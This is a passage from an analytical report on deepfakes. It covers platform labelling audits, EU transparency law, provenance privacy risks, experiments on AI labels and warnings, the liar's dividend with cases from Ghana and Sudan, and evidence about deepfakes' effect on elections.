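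Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. By then, every platform except Instagram had improved. Indicator found that the result depended on the generator, the platform and even the device used for the upload.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test. On 21 September 2026, the researchers used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted the files from new accounts on four platforms and checked for labels after 24 hours. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

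| Platform | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About 33% | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |

The change at Instagram is too large to be due to chance, but it may not all be improvement, because the two audits used different tools and possibly different devices. The September percentages are also rough because each tool supplied at most one image and one video, so a single file changes a platform's rate by six points or more.

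Rijsbosch and colleagues describe the uploads as carrying standard provenance signals, but the two files from one tool, Luma, had only a visible watermark. Excluding Luma's files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads (65%). They missed about a third of the uploads that carried a machine-readable mark, even though nobody had tried to hide it.

The pattern of failures suggests that the problem was more often how the platforms read the marks than the marks themselves. All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini. TikTok and YouTube labelled none of the files from OpenAI, even though those files carried a C2PA record and SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. X labelled neither of the Adobe files, which also had C2PA records.

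The researchers then downloaded the posts where they could. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read. Only TikTok consistently added a new record of its label to the file. On the other platforms, anyone who saved a labelled video and reposted it elsewhere would usually be sharing a copy with less information than the original.

Test uploads show how platforms treat cooperative users. To see what happens to other people's posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts using keywords about AI and others such as "flood", "war" and "trump", then examined 500 by hand. Among posts found with the non-AI keywords, they identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) carried a platform's AI label. With so few cases, the true rate for such posts could be between about a fifth and almost half. The reviewers also counted only fakes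 with clear visual signs, so they may have missed the most convincing ones.

Posts with keywords such as "madewithai" were much more likely to have labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that people who mention AI in a caption may be more likely to label the post themselves and less likely to remove marks. If so, marking works best on people who are not trying to deceive anyone, and the labelling rate for disinformation could be low even when the overall rate is high.

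Some labels are also easy to miss. In the full collection, only 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible. Viewers had to open the post's description to find the rest.

### Legal duties as of December 2026

Most of the systems in these audits began as voluntary commitments. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act now makes marking a legal duty and divides the responsibility between two groups.

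Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply generators, to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the people and organisations that use the generators, to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines partly as media that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of systems already on the market. The extension covers only the marking duty, so deployers have had to disclose deepfakes since August, however old the tool is. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), providers who fail to mark their output risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever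 is higher.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, sets out one way to comply. It calls for providers to use both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark because no single technique is enough, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The Code names no standard for the metadata, but IPTC (2026) says that only C2PA's meets the description.

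By that measure, many tools still fell short in September. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested ten and could verify a C2PA record from six. They could also detect an invisible watermark from only three of those six. Some of the others may have used watermarks that only the tools' makers can read. The test took place during the extension, so its results are a baseline for the new duty and not evidence that companies broke it.

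The Act leaves a gap that matters for disinformation because it exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. Rijsbosch and colleagues think this exemption could cover many social media users. A private citizen who made the fake polling announcement might have no duty under Article 50 to disclose that it was fake, though other laws could apply.

Article 50 also doesn't require platforms to read marks or show labels. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections and public debate. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure, and the Commission's election guidelines recommend that labels stay on content when users reshare it. Platforms can choose other measures, so a provider could mark every file as Article 50 requires and viewers might still see no label.

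Other places are adopting similar rules. California's AI Transparency Act requires the providers it covers to embed hidden disclosures in generated images, video and audio, and to offer users a visible one. Rijsbosch and colleagues also list China among the jurisdictions that require marking. Indicator reported in March that AI labeling rules had passed or were about to take effect in India, South Korea and Vietnam.

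### Risks to journalists and activists

Someone who films soldiers attacking civilians needs other people to believe the recording, but may be in danger if anyone can trace it. A record of the time, place and device could make the recording more credible but also easier to trace. Leibowicz and colleagues warned in 2021 that marking media could put journalists and rights defenders at risk in this way.

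C2PA responds that its records are optional and need not identify a person. The signature usually belongs to the company that made the camera or software, not to the user. An editor can also remove sensitive assertions, such as the location, and the record then shows that something was removed. For generated media, the EU Code similarly recommends extra metadata only if that metadata contains no personal or commercial data, according to the law firm PLMJ.

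These safeguards help only people who know about them and have time to use them. An activist may not realise that a phone has recorded the location, or may not have time to remove it before sending the file. If each camera has its own key, signatures could also link two anonymous videos to the same device. A government could also require the names that the standard leaves optional.

The other objection is that some people cannot provide a provenance record, because they may have old phones or have to send footage through apps that strip the data. An official accused of abuse could then use the missing credentials to cast doubt on the video. C2PA's supporters can reply that a missing record proves nothing. That is true while records are rare, but it becomes less true as more people use the standard.

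If half of disputed clips were fake, no fake had a valid camera record, and 2% of genuine clips reached viewers with one, a clip without a record would have a 50.5% chance of being fake. A missing record would therefore be almost no evidence of fakery. If 95% of genuine clips had records, the chance would be 95%. Viewers could then reasonably infer that an average clip without a record was probably fake, but they could not infer the same about a clip from a region where few phones can sign anything. Viewers who applied the average there would reject genuine evidence because the people who recorded it could not afford phones that sign clips.

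A newsroom can verify such a clip in other ways and add its own signed record when it publishes. The newsroom then vouches for the recording without naming the person who made it. This does not help people whose footage never reaches a newsroom.

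## Labels, warnings and the denial of real recordings

Few viewers open a provenance record or run a watermark checker, so they learn about a post mostly from its label. The European Union's disclosure rules are based on the assumption that people will discount a video if they know it is a deepfake. Researchers have tested that assumption and examined how labelling some posts affects the way viewers judge unlabelled ones.

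### Labels about AI and labels about truth

*Unspectacular Feed* distinguishes process-based labels, which describe how content was made ("AI-generated"), from harm-based labels, which warn that it may mislead ("False: all polling stations are open").

In the election example, a process-based label could be accurate and still leave voters misinformed about the polling stations. The same label would appear on an authorised dub of a genuine speech but not on old footage with a false caption.

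Harm-based labels are harder to produce than process-based ones, because somebody has to establish what is false. Software can apply a process-based label as soon as it finds a mark in the file, which is probably one reason platforms and legislators have favoured labels about AI.

In the research that *Unspectacular Feed* reviews, AI labels and harm-based labels both reduced belief in misleading posts. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post. Harm-based labels, or labels that combined both messages, were better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

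Experiments with labels on text have had mixed results. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better than the volunteer panels in most such studies. Readers judged an article less accurate when it carried an AI label, but the label had limited broader effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read messages about four policy proposals. Of those who saw a label saying who or what had written the message, 94.6% believed the label, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were, how accurate people thought they were or whether people intended to share them.

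Labels ought to matter more for photographs and recordings than for arguments about policy. Readers can reasonably judge an argument on its merits, whoever wrote it, but a photograph or recording counts as evidence only if a camera or microphone captured the event.

### What happens to the posts without a label

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested image labels on 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each person saw 24 social media posts and said whether they believed the claim in each. The claims were true or false, and the images were AI-generated or human-made, with six posts for each combination. One group saw no labels. Another saw an "AI-Generated" tag on every AI image. In a third group, one in three posts was mislabelled, so some AI images had no tag and some human-made images had one.

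The table compares the people who saw labels, right or wrong, with those who saw none.

| Claim and image | Example | Change when labels were present |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | A mob stormed a hospital in Birmingham, England | More people correctly rejected the claim |
| True claim, AI image | Lady Gaga will appear in a television series | Fewer people correctly believed the claim |
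| False claim, human-made image | An unknown species was seen in Chernobyl | Fewer people correctly rejected the claim |
| True claim, human-made image | Somebody tried to save ballots from arson | No significant change |

People correctly rejected false claims with AI images slightly more often when the image had a label (84.9% of the time) than when it did not (82.1%). Across all the posts, however, participants who saw labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones (d = 0.05, where researchers conventionally call 0.2 small). They seem to have treated a label as a sign that a claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true, and the labels did not prompt them to think harder about the claims.

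The lower belief in true claims matters little for now, since few news organisations illustrate stories with realistic AI images. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found so few real examples that they had to write true captions for AI images from false posts. The greater belief in false claims with human-made images is more worrying, because miscaptioned photographs, a common kind of cheap fake, are still a large part of visual misinformation. Labelling AI images could make people more likely to believe these false captions.

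Fact-check warnings have a similar side effect, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. When some posts carry a warning, people believe the rest more, perhaps because they assume somebody has checked them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants, so a help page would probably not remove it. However, the effect may depend on the medium. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI labels on news headlines did not make the unlabelled ones more believable.

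The platform audits showed that labels are often missing. Participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study kept relying on labels even when a third were wrong, and they were more likely to believe a false claim if its AI image had no label. A forger who removes the mark from a file therefore avoids the label, and its absence may also make the forgery somewhat more believable.

About 76% of the participants who had seen labels still wanted them on real platforms. Yet 67% of those who had seen only correct labels thought they had noticed unlabeled AI images. Being asked may have led them to think so, but their answers suggest that a platform could label everything correctly and still struggle to earn its users' trust.

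Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that platforms should also certify authentic material, as YouTube does when provenance data confirms that a camera captured a video. People in their survey were generally too sceptical, rejecting true claims more readily than they accepted false ones. Certification would help reduce this scepticism, but it would further disadvantage genuine footage that has no provenance record.

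### Watching a video after a warning

Viewers who know that a particular video is fake provide a harder test of the assumption behind disclosure rules. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. They made their own videos so that no participant could have seen them before. In the first two experiments, a fictional local official appeared to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer appeared to admit that somebody had seen her eating meat.

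Before watching the video, some participants read that it had "been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. After watching, everyone rated whether the person was guilty, on a scale from −3 to +3 with "impossible to say" in the middle, and explained the rating. The table shows the share in each group who judged the person guilty at least partly because of what the video showed.

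| Video | Warning | Official (second experiment) | Influencer (third experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | None | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake | General reminder | 62.5% | – |
| Deepfake | "This video is a deepfake" | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real | None | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real | General reminder | 82.1% | – |
| Real | "This video is a deepfake" (untrue) | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Real, with the confession obscured by noise | None | 10.4% | – |

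The specific warning helped a good deal, but about half of the people who received it still used the fake confession as evidence. In the first experiment, deepfake viewers who received this warning rated the official's guilt at 0.87 on average, while people who could not hear the confession rated it at −0.40. The difference was large (d = 0.96), though it was smaller in the second experiment (d = 0.60).

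Some of these viewers may have disbelieved the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore looked separately at people who had received a warning and said that the video was fake. Between 45% and 54% of them, depending on the experiment, still relied on the video's content to conclude that the person was guilty.

The design may exaggerate the effect. The characters were fictional, and participants knew almost nothing about them beyond the video. As the researchers acknowledge, someone could believe that the clip was a deepfake and still assume it was meant to show what had happened in the story. The researchers also excluded people who could not answer a question about a detail in the video, such as where the money was hidden. This is a standard attention check, but it may have removed some viewers who heeded the warning and ignored the rest. The groups in the table had only 34 to 60 members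 each.

In the third experiment, 80% of those who received the specific warning and recognised the deepfake explained their judgement by pointing to something in the video itself, such as a visual defect. Only 20% mentioned the warning. If viewers accept a warning mainly when they can see a flaw, warnings will become less convincing as generators improve. A false warning about the real video of the influencer did not make people significantly more likely to think it was fake, perhaps because they looked for flaws and found none.

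Other studies agree that a deepfake can do damage even after people learn or suspect it is fake, but they differ on how long the damage lasts. In Petrova's experiment (*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, 2026), deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected them, and fact-checks did not fully restore it. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), 443 people encountered invented political scandals as homemade deepfake videos, synthetic audio or text. The deepfakes planted false memories and in some cases reduced people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than text. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting measurable change in beliefs or memories after the researchers told participants the truth. A debriefing by the people who made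 the video is much more thorough than a platform's label, so this result is probably the best a correction can achieve.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* tested warnings about a fake video in which a witness accused somebody of a crime. Undermining the witness's credibility as well did not make the warnings more effective. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 listeners tried to mark the synthetic parts of recordings. Provenance labels had no overall effect on their performance, and they detected fully synthetic speech less often than chance would predict.

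General reminders that deepfakes exist caused a different problem. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the reminder made people less willing to judge the official guilty, including when the video was real, although it did not make them more likely to think that either video was fake. On the seven-point scale, average guilt ratings for the real confession fell from 2.18 to 1.49. The researchers advise against such reminders because they may spread cynicism about all video. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite two other studies in which warnings made people equally suspicious of real and fake clips.

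### What a politician gains by calling a scandal fake

A politician caught on a genuine recording can exploit public suspicion of deepfakes to dismiss it as fake. Chesney and Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend" in their 2019 article, and researchers have since extended the term to cover dismissing any true story as misinformation.

For *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some read a transcript and others watched a clip of about ten seconds. They then saw a response that the researchers had written and attributed to the politician.

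Some participants saw no response. Others saw a denial that appealed to uncertainty by suggesting that nobody can know what is true any more, and a third group saw one that blamed political opponents, inviting supporters to rally round the politician. The researchers then measured willingness to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and combined the answers into one index.

| Denial | Gain in support: text | Gain in support: video |
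|---|---|---|
| Appeal to uncertainty, 2021 | 0.19 | None |
| Appeal to uncertainty, 2022 | 0.24 | None |
| Blaming opponents, 2021 | 0.15 | None |
| Blaming opponents, 2022 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

These figures are in standard deviations and compare each denial with silence. "None" means no statistically significant gain. For text, the largest gain on any single question was a little under 0.3 points on a five-point scale. In the 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. The denials worked on independents and even on supporters of the other party.

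Denial was much less effective against video than against text. Schiff and colleagues expected this, because people tend to believe what they see. But the comparison is imperfect because the denials also differed. The politician called the text story false and misleading, but claimed that the video was a deepfake. The claim that a video was fabricated may be harder to believe than the claim that a report is wrong, whatever the evidence.

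The table therefore contains little evidence that politicians benefit from deepfakes in particular. The clearest gains came from denying written stories, which politicians did long before AI. In the one experiment that compared answers to a written scandal, politicians who appealed to uncertainty received 0.10 standard deviations more support than those who apologised. They received 0.06 more than those who simply said "I did not say that", but this difference could easily be due to chance.

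Video may also have become less resistant to denial since 2022. The only gain from denying a video appeared in the later experiment, by which time the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. The researchers also suggest other explanations, including the American elections just before it and a different pool of participants. All five experiments predate generators whose short clips many people cannot tell from real footage. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a false warning reduced the share of people who used the real confession as evidence of guilt from 89.7% to 65.8%. That warning seemed to come from a platform, though, and people might give less weight to a denial by the accused.

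Strong belief in video also harms honest politicians. Schiff and colleagues point out that someone who truthfully calls a video a deepfake may gain no more than someone who lies about it. The official in the fake polling announcement would face this problem and would need evidence from somebody else that the announcement was fake.

Fact-checks may help against false denials. In one of the experiments, the gain from a denial was only 0.08 standard deviations, and it disappeared when participants also read a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim. But this result concerns text, and participants saw the scandal, the denial and the correction within minutes of each other, while in a real campaign the correction may arrive days later.

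Schiff and colleagues found that a single false denial did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a denial than after an apology, possibly because an apology confirms that journalists were right. They did not test the effect on voters of hearing such denials repeatedly over months.

### A real speech in Ghana

During Ghana's 2024 election campaign, Matthew Opoku Prempeh, the governing party's candidate for vice-president, told small-scale miners that the government would return their seized excavators. The promise was highly controversial because illegal mining has badly damaged the country's forests and rivers. Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025) report that a clip of his remarks spread within minutes and that his campaign team quickly dismissed it as doctored. anlen and Wojciak say that the candidate himself called it a deepfake.

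Journalists had more evidence than usual, including several versions of the speech filmed from different angles, with the same words in each. A sign language interpreter had been on stage, so the broadcaster GHOne asked two other interpreters what the signs meant, but their answers differed. The campaign did not change its account, and the newsrooms lacked the tools and expertise for a forensic analysis, so they asked WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force for help.

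Four expert teams examined the footage, two of them using detectors, and none found evidence of AI manipulation. The teams relied mainly on the scene itself, including the crowd, the interpreter and the match between lips, sound and gestures from every angle. They reasoned that AI at the time could not produce a whole moving body so consistently from several viewpoints. The campaign fell silent after the findings.

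Even so, anlen and Wojciak say that the experts struggled to provide evidence for their conclusion, because proving that nobody manipulated a recording is harder than finding manipulation. One convincing trace, such as a mouth that detaches from the face for three frames, is enough to show that a clip is fake, but an expert who wants to show that it is genuine has to rule out every method of forgery, including methods the expert has never seen. The expert also has to do this for the whole clip, since changing one word could reverse a promise.

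Detectors have the same asymmetry. The detector in the newsroom example flags 90% of fakes and 3% of genuine clips, so a flag is 90/3 = 30 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine clip, while a clean result is only 97/10 = 9.7 times as likely for a genuine clip as for a fake. Running more detectors adds little if they all miss the same fakes, and a politician can always claim that the forger used a method newer than the detectors.

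The experts' argument about camera angles will also weaken as generators improve. Evidence from outside the files should remain convincing for longer. If several people who do not know each other each filmed the speech and posted it that day, a forger would have needed their cooperation as well as good software. A leaked private conversation is much easier to deny because it usually has no such witnesses.

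Prempeh's case was not isolated. According to Agunwa and Cobbinah, a third of the cases that reached the response force in 2024 involved politicians who claimed that authentic content was AI-generated. The force's cases are not a representative sample, but the figure means that experts with little time spent much of it defending real recordings.

Ghanaian politicians and their supporters also learned to imitate labels. Newsrooms there publish "news cards", graphics with a headline and the outlet's logo, and forgers began to make fake ones. Several outlets responded by stamping the forgeries "FAKE NEWS". Partisans then put the same stamp on any card they disliked, including true ones. GHOne started attaching recordings of politicians' words to its cards, which made its reports harder to deny, although a politician can still claim that a recording is a voice clone.

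### Why commenters in Sudan rejected a fake

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) examines how people responded to a fake recording during Sudan's civil war. In March 2024, an Israeli news presenter posted audio on X in which General al-Burhan, the head of the army, seemed to order attacks on civilians. The caption called him the head of the Muslim Brotherhood in Sudan. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, found that the audio was AI-generated.

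Mohamed classified 106 of the most-liked comments. Of these, 82.1% expressed distrust of the post and 9.4% trusted it. That looks like an audience with good defences, until one reads the reasons for the distrust:

| Reason for distrust | Share of reasons |
|---|---|
| The source is biased or corrupt | 37% |
| The facts are wrong or inconsistent | 19.2% |
| The recording is real, but the caption misrepresents it | 16.4% |
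| Support for al-Burhan or his army | 15.1% |
| The recording is fake or made with AI | 10.3% |
| Other | 2.1% |

Mohamed describes the 10.3% as a share of comments, but it must be a share of all the reasons given, because each comment could have up to three reasons and the column adds up to about 100%. The 87 distrustful comments contained 146 reasons in total. In about 15 of those comments, or one in six, people said the recording was fake. In roughly 24, more than a quarter, they accepted the fake audio as real and disputed the caption. One commenter defended the supposed order by saying the buildings stood near military sites.

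Mohamed concludes that people rejected the post mostly because it clashed with their political views, but the evidence supports a somewhat weaker claim. Distrust of a foreign presenter may be partisan, but it can also be a sensible shortcut, and the commenters who said that al-Burhan does not lead the Muslim Brotherhood were correcting a factual error in the caption. Comments are also an imperfect record of belief. The most-liked ones come from vocal users whom X's algorithm had shown the post, and classifying the comments required considerable interpretation. Still, it is clear that few of these people gave technical signs as their reason. Shin (2026), in *Seeing through the fake*, similarly finds that shortcuts such as a post's source or popularity often override analysis when people judge deepfakes.

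Mohamed also studied an attempt to claim the liar's dividend. In 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him and two others was AI-generated, although investigations showed that it was authentic. Of 105 comments on his statement, 91.4% rejected it and 1.9% believed him. By the same arithmetic, nearly half of the comments rejecting his claim argued that AI could not have produced the recording, with its inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. Many commenters also disliked Ardol, so they had reason to look for such details. Their technical argument was right in 2023 but would be less reliable today.

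Denials worked much better when people wanted to believe them. Early in Sudan's war, supporters of the army claimed that Hemedti, the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that every new video of him was AI-generated or showed a double. Beam Reports later surveyed people about the rumour. Among 378 who had seen a video of him after hearing he was dead, 52.6% believed it was real and 47.4% distrusted it or were unsure. Very few deepfakes were circulating in Sudan at the time, so people did not need to see many fakes to doubt genuine footage.

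These cases are a problem for any defence that assumes viewers ask whether AI made a file. A heatmap over al-Burhan's voice would have meant little to someone who had already rejected the presenter or who thought the order was justified. The 82.1% who distrusted the post may also be poorly protected against the next one, because a fake that flattered their side and came from an account they liked would pass most of the tests they applied.

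Fact-checkers still need technical analysis to establish what happened, but what they publish has to answer their audience's doubts. For the polling announcement, that means saying that the stations are open, explaining how anyone can confirm it, and having people whom voters in that district trust, ideally from both parties, say the same. Mohamed recommends measures that work against any kind of false content, such as faster fact-checks, public education and WhatsApp numbers where people can forward suspicious messages. These have limits too, because Sudanese users often accuse fact-checkers of bias when a correction goes against their side, and a more accurate detector would not change that.

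## Whether the countermeasures have reduced harm

Companies that run detectors and labels can report how many files they flagged, but they can rarely say how many people they kept from being misled, which is the figure needed to judge whether deepfake defences reduce harm.

### What would count as evidence

A countermeasure reduces the harm from a fake only if somebody finds the fake in time, somebody acts on it, the action reaches the audience, and the audience's beliefs or behaviour change as a result. Even a very accurate detector can therefore prevent little harm if a later step fails. The table uses hypothetical percentages to show how these steps affect the potential harm from one platform's deepfakes.

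| Step | Share that passes this step | Share left after this step |
|---|---|---|
| The platform scans the fake before many people see it | 60% | 60% |
| The detector flags it | 90% | 54% |
| A reviewer labels it | 50% | 27% |
| Viewers it would have misled notice the label | 40% | 10.8% |
| Those viewers discount the fake | 30% | 3.2% |

The platform prevents about 3% of the harm. A perfect detector would raise this to only 3.6%, while doubling the share of viewers who notice the label would raise it to 6.5%. The percentage for each step applies only to what passed the previous step, so the steps don't have to be independent. The calculation treats every fake as equally harmful.

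Removal stops people from seeing a clip, so it doesn't depend on them noticing or believing a label. If the platform removed the flagged clips after half of their eventual audience had watched them, it would prevent 13.5% of the harm. It would also remove any genuine clips that the reviewers had wrongly confirmed as fake.

Accuracy scores and labelling rates each measure only one step of a defence against deepfakes. To show that the defence reduced harm, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. A platform could introduce a warning in randomly chosen districts first, then ask voters in all districts whether they knew where and when to vote. Experiments on this scale are possible. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites one on Facebook and Instagram that removed political ads for six weeks before the 2020 American presidential election and found no effect on political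 knowledge or turnout. An experiment with deepfake warnings would be harder to justify because it would leave some voters without a protection the platform believed worked. Deepfakes may also be too rare in any one district for researchers to detect a difference.

Without such experiments, most of the evidence comes from looking back at elections.

### The 2024 elections

The United States, India, Indonesia, Britain and the European Union all held elections in 2024, and Raza found no documented case in which a deepfake video decided a result. Many people had expected the year to go badly. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, had described deepfakes of politicians as "an atomic bomb" that could change voters' preferences, according to Calvet-Bademunt. The World Economic Forum had ranked AI-driven misinformation as the leading global risk for the next two years.

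Raza uses three incidents to show how fakes came to light. In the earliest, a fake recording that seemed to implicate the pro-European politician Michal Šimečka in electoral fraud spread during the media silence two days before Slovakia's September 2023 parliamentary election. Fact-checkers flagged it from its context, not with a detector. The pro-Russian candidate, Robert Fico, won. Researchers cited by Simon and Altay argue that distrust of institutions and existing support for Fico's message explain both the clip's popularity and the result. This explanation is plausible, but it does not establish how many votes the clip changed.

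In New Hampshire, up to 20,000 voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Reporters and investigators with subpoenas traced the calls, and the Federal Communications Commission issued a $6 million fine. The fine may discourage imitators, but it came too late to help anyone who had believed the call.

The Indonesian case was a video of the former dictator Suharto, which circulated widely before users and journalists identified it as AI-generated. It provides little evidence about detection, because Suharto died in 2008 and viewers who knew that could tell without software that he had not recorded a new message.

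Raza adds that when investigators used machine learning on known fakes, they generally did so to confirm what people had already found. However, a list of well-known incidents will overstate the share that people caught, because a clip that a platform's detector removed after ten views would probably not be on the list.

Simon and Altay also collected estimates of how much of the misleading or viral content around these elections involved AI:

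| Place | What was counted | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers examined | 1.9% |
| United States | Election misinformation tracked by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Several countries | Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms | Under 1% |
| Several countries | 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% |

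Fact-checkers can count only the AI content they recognise, so the true shares may be higher. But only very large errors could hide a large share. For AI's share on Meta's platforms to have been 10%, fact-checkers would have had to mistake at least nine in ten AI-generated items for something else. Meta also has an interest in reporting a low figure, though the independent estimates are similar.

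The effect on election results is harder to judge. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute studied more than 100 national elections since 2023 and identified AI interference in 19, according to Government Technology. They found no clear sign that results had departed from what polls predicted. But comparing results with polls can detect only large effects. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a fake that shifted the vote by half a point could decide a close race without this comparison revealing it. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out "strong, measurable effects" of AI on elections but not subtler ones.

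One partial explanation for the lack of strong effects is that votes are hard to change by any means. An analysis of 40 field experiments put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choices in general elections at zero. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal impact. People also have limited attention, and those who want misinformation can already find plenty.

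This argument is weaker for lies about how to vote. The New Hampshire calls did not have to change anyone's opinion of a candidate to do harm, and neither would the fake announcement about closed polling stations. A committed supporter who believes the announcement may stay at home. National polling would not detect the harm such a fake could do in one district.

### Conflicts and campaigns since 2024

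Events in 2025 showed that a deepfake can spread widely without being convincing. In Tech Policy Press, WITNESS describes fake videos of missile strikes during the fighting between Israel and Iran, many with little attempt at realism. A viral deepfake from the conflict between India and Pakistan showed a Pakistani general conceding defeat. During protests in Los Angeles over immigration raids, people shared AI-generated videos of National Guard deployments alongside old clips that chatbots had miscaptioned.

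WITNESS argues that these fakes work by arriving first and overwhelming moderators. This fits the time pressure in the election example, but the article does not measure how many people believed the videos or acted on them.

American campaigns used generative AI much more openly in the 2026 midterm elections. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 ads containing AI-generated material, most of which did not disclose this to voters (Raw Story, *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads*, 2026). The vast majority came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in fictional scenarios, according to Chris Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026). Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) mentions defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

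These reports date from October, before the vote, so they describe production and spending rather than effects. The $137 million is also small for American campaigns, at less than 1% of the more than $15 billion that Simon and Altay give as total spending in the 2024 election cycle. The ads still weaken any claim that political deepfakes remained rare after 2024. Most detectors are designed for unknown attackers who hide, whereas these ads come from campaigns that buy advertising. A campaign knows whether it used AI, so a disclosure rule could cover its ads without a detector.

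Josephine Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026), written after a deepfake involving the Texas politicians Ken Paxton and James Talarico, reports experts' concern that voters will also start to doubt genuine footage. Such doubt would increase the liar's dividend, but this was a prediction, not a finding about the midterms.

Voters who asked a chatbot whether a suspicious file was real would often have got little help. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center, a legal and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026, with follow-up tests in October. Most of the chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the files themselves. But they consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. A voter who sees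 the polling announcement might therefore do better to ask a chatbot whether the stations are closed than whether the video is real.

### Whether preparation deterred attacks

Preparation by researchers, platforms and governments might explain why the expected wave of deceptive political videos did not appear in 2024. Raza gives three replies to this explanation.

People caught the known deepfakes, so detectors can't be credited with catching them. Detectors may still have deterred others, because a propagandist who expects to be exposed may never make the video.

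Raza also examined the evidence that platforms used detectors at all. The platforms' transparency reports for 2024 describe how they enforced content rules, but do not document deepfake detectors that covered enough material to protect several national elections. This makes strong deterrence less likely but does not rule it out, since a platform may keep its best detector secret, as Leibowicz and colleagues recommend in some cases. Deterrence also depends on what forgers believe, so even a detector that works badly could discourage a forger who knew of it only from advertising.

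Raza says that anyone who claims deterrence should be able to point to fakes that detection suppressed and that would otherwise have caused the catastrophe. The published literature contains no such examples. Raza is right to put the burden of proof on those who credit the defences, but such examples would be evidence of suppression rather than deterrence, because a deterred forger would have created nothing to suppress.

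The replies show that nobody has demonstrated deterrence by detectors, though it may have occurred. There is some evidence for other deterrents, such as legal and reputational risks. Indian creators described these risks in interviews with Daepp and colleagues, which identify who held back and why.

Forgers might also have responded to better video detectors by switching to audio. Raza notes that the political fakes that most plausibly affected elections were audio recordings. But cloned speech is cheap to make and hard to check against other footage, so forgers may have preferred it even without better video detectors.

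A better test would compare similar elections in which platforms had prepared to different degrees. The Turing Institute's 19 cases are a small sample for that comparison, especially if the best-prepared countries also had the strongest news media and election authorities.

### How large the threat is

Simon and Altay believe that concern about AI distracts from larger threats to elections, such as politicians who lie, rules that keep people from voting, and the intimidation of election officials. Their argument is mainly about democracies, and it depends on most people continuing to get their news from sources that would lose their audience if they published fakes.

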